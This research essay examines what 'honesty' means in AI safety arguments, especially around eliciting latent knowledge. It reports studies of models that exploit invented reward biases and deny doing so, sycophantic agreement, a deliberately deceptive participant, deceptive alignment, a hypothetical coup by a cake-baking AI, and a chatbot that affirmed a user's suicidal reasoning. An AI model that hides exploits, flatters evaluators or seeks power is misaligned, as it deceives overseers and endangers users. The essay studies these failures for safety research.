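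The adapter learns from reviews by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude writes a task, such as commenting on a user's essay, with two sets of instructions, only one of which tells the model to avoid upsetting the user. The model answers, and Claude writes the review knowing which instructions led to which answer. Dietz and colleagues designed the reviews this way because of a problem much like ARC's. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the adapter would most easily learn to imitate that person.

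They tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing exercise designed at Anthropic. This model has learned to exploit biases that its trainers invented, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention the populations of countries, and to deny doing so. Half of the test answers exploited a bias and half were clean. The results, in per cent, were:

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
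|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| The same, with the adapter off while rereading the answer | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

The ordinary Llama is the fairer comparison, because the trainers had specifically taught the other model never to confess. The ordinary Llama caught nearly half the exploits without knowing about the invented biases, so many of those exploits must have looked odd from the text alone.

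The written reviews are better evidence than the verdicts because they often named the exact bias, although none of the biases appeared in the adapter's training examples. Dietz and colleagues also switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked about hidden behaviour in other languages. The model replied that it asked for tips when writing in German and added unnecessary colour words when writing in Spanish. An outsider would have had no text to infer this from, so the knowledge must have come from the model's own parameters.

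The persona's accuracy does not show that it was reading the state that produced a particular answer, because an adapter that is on during the rereading changes the activations it reviews. When Dietz and colleagues prevented this, so that the persona worked from the model's original activations, it missed many more exploits (last row of the table). The adapter may need to process the answer in its own way, but the version with the most direct access to the original state was not the most accurate.

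In another experiment, Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona relied on clues in the text. They swapped the instructions, so that an answer written under neutral instructions appeared under biased ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model reviewing its own answers, and by 4.5 points for a Gemma model trained and tested on answers from Qwen, where it had no intentions of its own to remember. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning, but say the figure is approximate because the two sets of answers may differ in other ways. The experiment still suggests that clues in the text account for a good part of the result.

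The first-person style of the reviews is not evidence of introspection either. Claude had instructions to write "I decided to" and to avoid "It appears that", so the adapter learned to write as if from memory.

If the persona does report what the model knows, it is not obvious who has been honest, because the main model still exploits the bias and would still deny it if asked. The persona makes the system more legible, as a direct translator attached to a deceptive planner would, but it does not make the main model sincere. The persona also does only a modest amount of translation. Some reviews mention a fictional Oxford study by name, which suggests that the model had learned about the biases partly from written descriptions that were already in English.

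The persona did badly at detecting invented statistics unless it had trained on them, though it did well on most other unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false. If so, even a sincere report would not reveal the invention. They propose making the persona rely less on the text by training it to report what the model intended before it can see what the model said. Researchers could test whether this works by keeping the text fixed and varying what the model has concluded, as in the swimming pool experiment.

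Adapters can also report a model's general habits. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter on many models, each with a different known behaviour, to describe whichever behaviour the model has, in the hope that it will also work on models whose behaviour is unknown. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven versions of Qwen3 14B with hidden behaviours, such as replying in French whenever a certain code appears. The rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions. Where the adapter failed, it described a wrong behaviour, rather than none, more than 95% of the time.

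They instead train a new adapter for each model. They average the model's activations on prompts from its training data, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and treat the difference as the direction of the learned behaviour. The adapter learns to keep this direction active while the model answers questions such as whether it responds in any unusual way. A further penalty stops the model from replying in French, for instance, when it should be describing that habit in English. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

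When Kutsyk and Zieliński used a random direction instead, the model reported nothing useful, so the reports do depend on something inside it. But the adapter forces the behaviour into the answer whatever the model would otherwise have said, which makes this closer to translation than to sincere reporting. Auditors also need the training data to find the direction, and a direction computed from prompts about fish might partly reflect the topic of fish rather than what the model does when asked about them. One could check this with two models that had learned different responses to the same prompts, since faithful reports would differ between them.

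### Asking for an ideal evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model how good its feedback is instead of correcting its reports. Each training prompt includes a label describing the evaluator, and the model learns how its answers should vary with the label. In use, the model receives a label for a better evaluator than any in its training. The hope is that a model that knows more than its evaluators will then use that knowledge.

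One experiment used addition problems with one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer, and a Qwen2.5 7B model had to say whether it was correct. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one. It always earned more for accepting a right answer than for rejecting one. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which a label showed as an evaluator "suggestibility" of 33% to 100%. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0%.

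The model trained with unshuffled labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one whose labels were shuffled. In six of nine training runs, the model learned to use the label well, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

For an ideal evaluator, labelled 0%, the model also only had to extend a rule it had been trained on. For every label below about 67%, s is less than 1, so the model earned more reward in training for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it. For the model without labels, s averaged 1, so the expected reward was the same whether it accepted or rejected a wrong answer. This may be why it ended up close to the original model's 47.4%.

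The other experiment called for behaviour that training had never rewarded. A Llama 3.1 8B model was trained on political answers with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with the evaluator's perspective. When then given a new label for an unbiased evaluator, it treated opposing views even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for the models with no labels or shuffled ones. The original Llama, without the slanted training, reached 82.0% when given the same request for balance, though it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore recovered part of the even-handedness lost through training on slanted data.

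Neither task required knowledge that people lack, so these results cannot show whether the method would reveal a faked diamond. Suppose the vault's owner used a label for an evaluator who knows everything that happened in the room. The model might work out what such an evaluator would mark as correct and answer that the diamond is gone. A direct translator would give the same answer, but the model would reach it by simulating the evaluator, which would require drawing on its own knowledge of the theft. The owner would learn of the theft, although the model would be predicting a verdict rather than sincerely asserting anything.

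But the model might take the ideal label as a hint about which real evaluator it was facing. No real evaluator knows everything, so it might imagine a very careful person with good cameras and answer "safe". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* responds that a model trying to learn about its evaluator has reason to take even unusual labels seriously, but admits uncertainty. Researchers could test this by giving a model a fact that no evaluator in training could have known and checking whether the model reports it when given the ideal label.

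### Questions without an answer key

All of these methods need someone who can recognise a good report during training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests a method meant to work without one. The method is peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict what other participants will say. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and a far smaller model acted as the expert. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training. Peer-prediction training recovered most of the accuracy lost through earlier training in deception.

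This works when the participants agree because their answers are true. But a shared misconception, or a shared habit of simulating people, would also help to predict the others' answers. Several human simulators watching the vault's footage would all answer "safe", and each answer would support the others. A harder test would give most of the participants the same misleading evidence and see whether the reward still favoured a participant that had not been misled.

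Rewards for correct answers can damage honesty even where an automatic check exists. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when such rewards teach a model to make claims it cannot support. It offers a way to predict this before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small models on an artificial task, a coding task and school mathematics, so it is unknown whether the prediction holds for large models or open-ended questions.

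An experiment closer to the SmartVault would train a model on raw sensor records that nobody had described in words, and have judges reward its answers after seeing only the video. The experimenters would know which videos were fake, but the judges would not. If the model said the diamond was gone when every judge would have accepted "safe", it would have put something it learned from numbers into English. Existing tests never required this because their secrets and objectives were already in plain English. To also test the model's sincerity, the experimenters could then give it a reason to say "safe" and ask again.

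## How the word honesty is used in arguments about AI safety

That experiment would give one result about translation and another about sincerity, and researchers could report either as a finding about honesty. This matters when someone argues that a system is safe because it is honest, since the two results support different conclusions.

### From honest answers to honest agents

Christiano used the word "honestly" in a series of 2021 posts, before the ARC report. He imagined a model that watches video of the last few days and answers questions about the near future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. If the model can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, it should say so when people ask. Christiano called this answering "honestly" and contrasted it with predicting what a person would answer, which would hide the blackmail whenever people had been fooled.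 One post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, uses the word in its title but names its formulas "IntendedAnswer" and "HumanAnswer". A follow-up by a collaborator, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, kept the original contrast.

Christiano also proposed an experiment, described in Evans's call for research, to test whether honesty "generalises". Researchers would train a network to translate German, Spanish and French into English, then to answer questions about the German and Spanish passages, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad. They would then test it on questions about the French passages. A network that translates French well probably has information about the speaker's tone. If it answered badly, it would be failing to report that information, but this would not require any intent to mislead.

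Some readers asked what "honestly" meant, and one doubted that there was any "real" answer to a question beyond a human one. Christiano replied that he didn't think anyone had a precise general definition, but that honest answering clearly differs from imitating people, who can be mistaken or manipulated. He gave the example of a model that says nobody entered a data centre when an intruder had got in and altered the surveillance logs to remove every trace. He would call that answer "wrong" and look for the cause. He regarded only training algorithms and stories about how they lead to bad consequences as fundamental. Other concepts were aids to finding such stories, and researchers could agree on their meaning as they went along.

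The first reader objected that "no one entered" might reasonably mean that no unauthorised person did. Another reader then wondered whether the whole disagreement came from the word "honestly" and suggested replacing it with "appropriately to the best of your knowledge". This phrase doesn't mention sincerity and is close to the requirement ARC later adopted, that a system must not give an answer when it "knows" a better one.

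In the ARC report, Christiano and colleagues call the good reporter the "direct translator", a name that describes a procedure rather than a virtue. They use "honest" only informally, and say they are not trying to define it, clarify "agency" or deal with the complexity of human values. They explain that it is hard even to say what one wants from a solution before there is a concrete situation that needs one. They describe *Truthful AI*, the proposal by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and others, as a family of norms against deliberately misrepresenting reality, and their own counterexamples as very simple obstructions to it. The human simulator is an awkward case for such norms because it misrepresents reality without doing so deliberately.

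Descriptions for other audiences used both kinds of language. In its report on the ELK competition, the Alignment Research Center described the direct translator as "faithfully conveying what happened". In the Astral Codex Ten retelling, someone asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model works out what a person would be most likely to believe and answers "yes", so a human simulator could claim to be honest when it is not.

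By 2026, a formal definition of the ELK problem included honesty. Friedl and colleagues require a solution to produce an agent that is capable, can answer questions, and is honest in their thin sense of the word.

One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, is also an author of two other papers from the same year that define "honesty" differently. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues tie honesty to reasons for trust. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". All three papers explain what they mean, but a result about honest AI in one may not hold under another's definition.

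### Arguments that use a system's own reports

To find out which sense of honesty an argument depends on, one can replace the word with a more specific description and check whether the conclusion still follows. In discussions of ELK, an honest system could be one that never asserts what it believes is false, one whose answers faithfully translate what it represents, or one whose internal representations people can inspect. None of the papers applies this test to these arguments, so the verdicts are this report's own.

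Evans gives a simple argument for research on honesty. An advanced system's actions may have consequences that are too difficult for people to evaluate or too slow to appear, which makes human feedback a poor source of rewards. But if the system honestly reports what it expects its actions to cause, trainers can include its assessment in the reward. After training, the system might also check its own actions. More speculatively, people could ask it how it would behave in hypothetical situations.

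In this argument, Evans describes an honest system as one that "reports what it believes to be the consequences of its actions". This requires the system to answer, whereas a system that only avoids asserting what it disbelieves could decline to comment on its plans, and the trainers would learn nothing. Faithful translation is enough if the system's predictions are accurate and people have words for the consequences that matter. Legible internals could also work, since the trainers could look up the predicted consequences themselves, but they would have to find the right representations for every action they wanted to judge.

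If a favourable report raises the reward, training may favour reassuring reports as well as good actions. The "robustly" honest systems that Evans asks for would have to withstand this pressure in particular.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate their plan with a deliberately silly example in which the most efficient way to produce a highly intelligent AI system is to train it to bake cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. Once the system, called Cakey, is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 for the rest of time. Christiano and colleagues hope to get Cakey's skills without the coup. They would search for instructions that let a person with AI assistants bake equally good cakes. The instructions might include a model of the world that nobody understands, so they would use a solution to ELK to connect it with concepts such as "people" being "alive".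 The assisted person could then score possible futures by whether people stay safe and keep their options open, and trainers could use the scores to train a new system.

This argument can be made without the word "honest". The ELK step requires a faithful translation of the world model, and a rule against insincere assertion would not help because the model asserts nothing. If people could find the concept "alive" by inspecting the model, legible internals would be enough.

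Christiano and colleagues expect the techniques for solving ELK to apply directly to deceptive alignment, where an AI system behaves well in training but seeks power once people deploy it, because both problems require a way to prefer an "honest" policy (their quotation marks) over another policy with the same loss. The honest policy is the direct translator in ELK and an agent that isn't hiding its goals in deceptive alignment.

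The comparison still makes sense without the word "honesty", because in both cases training could produce any of several models that score equally well. But a penalty that works for one problem may not work for the other. For example, penalising a reporter for relying on the predicted video would not reveal whether an agent was hiding its goals. Christiano and colleagues also suggest extracting what an agent knows instead of training the agent, which would use faithful translation directly.

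### Beliefs that suit the speaker

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and his co-authors prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard for AI systems. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, the paper gives two reasons. A system allowed to say only what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever it would benefit from saying, which the paper calls strategic delusion. Such a system may also state "negligent falsehoods", which it believes but should have recognised as probably false.

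Suppose trainers reward an AI sales assistant for each sale and penalise it each time it says something it believes is false. Training could teach the assistant to admit that a product is faulty, or it could raise the assistant's opinion of the product. Either way, the assistant would stop saying things it believes are false, so the argument holds against honesty in this narrow sense.

Strategic delusion does more damage to a system's performance if the standard is faithful translation. Suppose a reporter translates the conclusions of a predictor that also has to forecast a product's returns and complaints. If the predictor wrongly believed that the product was sound, its forecasts would get worse. ARC's requirement that the system still do its original job about as well therefore gives some protection against strategic delusion. But it would not protect beliefs that make no difference to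 the forecasts, and a system might use one set of representations for forecasting and another for talking. Negligent falsehoods would also remain, because a faithful translation of a careless predictor repeats its mistakes.

If people could read the system's internals, they might notice that it used one estimate of the product's quality to forecast returns and another to talk to customers. But if trainers started rewarding systems whose internals looked right to inspectors, training would put the same pressure on the internals as it had put on the statements.

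Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that both problems come from defining honesty too narrowly. On their trust-based account, deluding oneself to mislead others is part of a dishonest plan, as it was for the detective who swallowed a pill to believe that the earth is flat. A negligent falsehood is also dishonest on this account, because it gives the listener a reason for distrust. They add that truthfulness doesn't rule out misleading someone. In an example from Coleman and Kay, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

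Their reply is convincing for an agent that plans its own delusion. It is less helpful if gradient descent gives the sales assistant a flattering belief about the product, because then nobody has adopted a dishonest plan. Their closest example is Suze, the sycophantic friend, but she knows about her bias, and the assistant may not know how training shaped its beliefs. One could still call its statements dishonest, since a well-informed bystander would warn customers not to trust them. But to prevent this, trainers would have to check the assistant's beliefs against the facts, which is what a standard of truthfulness requires.

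### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues make a more ambitious argument from honesty to safety. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how probable statements are. It can predict what liars will do, and what would happen if people acted on its own predictions, but it isn't supposed to choose predictions for their effects. They call a predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, when those answers depend only on its starting assumptions, its data and the class of models it can use, and not on any preference about the consequences.

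The training data keeps facts separate from what people say. If the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data records only that the society said so. It records only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts. The predictor has to treat the truth of every other claim as an unknown that may help explain why someone made it. People can then ask whether something is true or whether someone would say it, as two different forms of question. In ARC's terms, this attempts to separate the direct translator from the human simulator by the form of the question.

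The predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the surrounding program asks the predictor how much this would raise the risk of a specified harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program withholds the answer or action. The predictor could defeat this check by underestimating the harm, so Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces such a dangerous predictor:

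probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, among all the predictors that training could start from. C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss. For instance, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at any level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most a hundred times more common, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

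Bengio and colleagues support this result with seven premises, four about the predictor's accuracy and three about its safety. The table shows what each premise requires in place of the word "honest".

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The data separates facts from what people say | Faithful translation, so that a factual question is about the fact |
| Training favours explaining people's statements by facts over imitating them | Faithful translation |
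| With enough computation, estimates approach the probabilities that the data supports | Calibration |
| Confident answers that the data doesn't support become very rare | Calibration |
| Serious harm requires many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones | Nothing |
| Predictors that make such errors are rare at every level of loss | Nothing |
| Training does not concentrate on these predictors | Training that ignores the consequences of answers |

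None of the premises requires a rule against saying what one believes is false. If the predictor's estimates are its beliefs, it can't break such a rule, however dangerous it is. If it also has hidden beliefs, the rule would rule out predictors that knowingly underestimate harm, but not those that believe their own low estimates. The last premise depends on how people train the predictor, and the word "disinterested" in the paper's title describes this better than "honesty" does.

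The theorem does not require legible internals either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK, because the network might hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements. They respond that a dangerous predictor would still have to make coordinated errors, which is unlikely under the theorem. Their system also includes an "Explainer", which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. The predictor gives each statement a probability that contributes to the final estimate. People can read this chain of reasoning, which makes at least part of the system legible.

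Doing without faithful translation is harder. Suppose the variable labelled "people come to harm" actually tracked whether anyone would report harm. The inequality could still hold, but it would limit only the risk of reported harm, so a plan that killed every witness might pass the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that a statement's meaning must come from the broader pattern of evidence, not only from its wording. They say the premise that factual questions will keep their meaning in informal subjects needs testing. They also say that their guarantee is relative to what the data supports, and that the data may not be enough to recognise every hazard.

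The human simulator is also a reason to doubt that C and R are small. Coordinated errors seem very unlikely if each one has to arise separately, but one simple rule could produce them all. A predictor that answered factual questions by imitating people would underestimate every danger that people overlook. Training might favour this rule even without rewarding any consequences, because most of the data records what people have said. The main defence is the premise that facts explain these statements better than imitation does. Researchers could test this premise by training a predictor on data where most sources share a mistake, withholding the measurements that correct it, and then asking the factual question. The remaining data would have to contain enough evidence to work out the right answer.

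This premise also determines how the argument relates to the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, who say that their results apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. Despite the apparent conflict, both papers can be right, because the theorem assumes a training strategy that is indifferent between honest agents and simulators, while Bengio and colleagues argue that their training favours factual answers. They also claim a low probability of danger rather than certain honesty. If the papers disagree, it is about what this kind of training favours.

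### Honesty, trust and alignment

Laskowski (2025) argues that honest AI systems are also aligned. As Nejati-Mehr and colleagues summarise the argument, acting honestly means meeting expectations based on shared norms, which vindicates other people's trust, and a system that meets these expectations is aligned. Laskowski discusses a Belgian man, increasingly worried about climate change, who died by suicide after a chatbot confirmed that his death would reduce his carbon footprint. Laskowski considers the chatbot's statement dishonest because human norms forbid giving people in crisis "true but profoundly dangerous information".

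Laskowski's argument fails if "honest" is replaced with any of the narrower terms. The chatbot could have made the same statement without asserting anything it disbelieved. A faithful translation of its knowledge might contain the same information, and legible internals would not have stopped it from answering. The conclusion depends on a broad sense of honesty that includes norms for protecting people. That sense is legitimate, but a high score on a benchmark like MASK would be little evidence that a system met it.

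Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reject Laskowski's conclusion because they reject the account of honesty it is based on. They also describe three limits on what honesty can contribute to AI safety.

Honesty is only one value among many, and this is the limit that applies most directly to Laskowski. Kindness can sometimes justify a dishonest answer, and saving a life may require one, so an honest system is not necessarily aligned. The same is true if "honest" means not asserting what one disbelieves, translating faithfully or being legible, since a system could have all of these properties and still openly carry out a harmful plan.

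Tying honesty to trust between persons sets another limit on the word's use. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to have no agency, so Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that its safety cannot also depend on honesty. Their argument does not affect the theorem, because "calibrated and disinterested" could replace "honest" throughout the paper. The argument might still help readers who see "honesty" in the title and expect a system of good character. The limit does not apply to faithful translation or legibility, since an instrument can have both.

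The last limit comes from social roles. Suppose someone asks whether ending their life would reduce their carbon emissions. A professor in an ethics seminar could honestly say yes and discuss what follows, but a friend would want to know why the person was asking. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest, provided she does not mislead the court.

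AI systems have no settled role. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, OpenAI envisions an agentic tool, while Anthropic likens Claude to a "brilliant friend" with the knowledge of a doctor or lawyer. A system might therefore mistake a question from someone in crisis for a research question. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that training systems for honesty without first giving them a clear role could be dangerous.

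This problem is less serious for the narrower properties. The rule against asserting what one believes is false varies less between roles, although a teacher may have to present a theory she rejects. A direct translator has the same task whoever asks the question, and legibility doesn't depend on a conversation. But somebody still has to decide who may ask which questions, because a translator that told everyone everything the predictor knew would give dangerous information to people in crisis. The broad sense of honesty includes some of this judgement, but people who ask only for faithful translation have to provide it separately.

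### Whether to keep the word

The best reason to keep the word "honesty" is that it directs attention to the failure that ELK is about. Calling the vault's answer "inaccurate" leaves open the possibility that the predictor didn't register the theft, while calling it "dishonest" suggests that the system had the right answer and gave a different one. In a chat assistant, honesty also covers failures that the narrower terms miss. Mary's reply to John was true and she believed it, but nobody would want an assistant to answer like that.

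Christiano's replies in 2021 suggest another reason for using the word loosely. He compared his method to mathematics, where people first agree on what counts as a valid proof and then develop shared intuitions by seeing which intuitions lead to proofs. If alignment researchers can likewise agree on algorithms and on how those algorithms might fail, they can use "honestly" loosely for a while. An early definition might have excluded failures that nobody had yet thought of. "Faithful translation" is also imprecise, because it depends on a map between two models of the world, and nobody can define that map in general.

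On the other hand, the word "honesty" suggests that the opposite of an honest reporter is a liar. People may then look for a motive to deceive and try to remove it, but the plain human simulator has no such motive. The word also makes it easy to draw the wrong conclusion from evidence. A developer could cite a model's high honesty score as evidence that the model would reveal a theft that only it had detected, although the benchmark tests only whether the model contradicts its own neutral answers.

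Whether a reply is honest also depends on what the system believes, which can be hard to determine. Evans asks whether GPT-3 "knows" that the answer to a question is yes if it can accurately predict that a scientist would say yes and a layperson would say no. Without an answer, nobody can say which reply from GPT-3 would be honest. Researchers who want a translation can instead ask for both predictions and investigate which one the model relies on in other tasks.

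The case for dropping the word "honest" is stronger for a reporter attached to a predictor than for an assistant that speaks for itself. "Direct translator" already describes what people want from the reporter, and "honest" mainly adds the idea of a speaker who might have lied. "Calibrated" and "disinterested" better describe the predictor in Scientist AI. People rely on an assistant not to mislead them with true statements or convenient omissions, and "honest" is the ordinary word for that.
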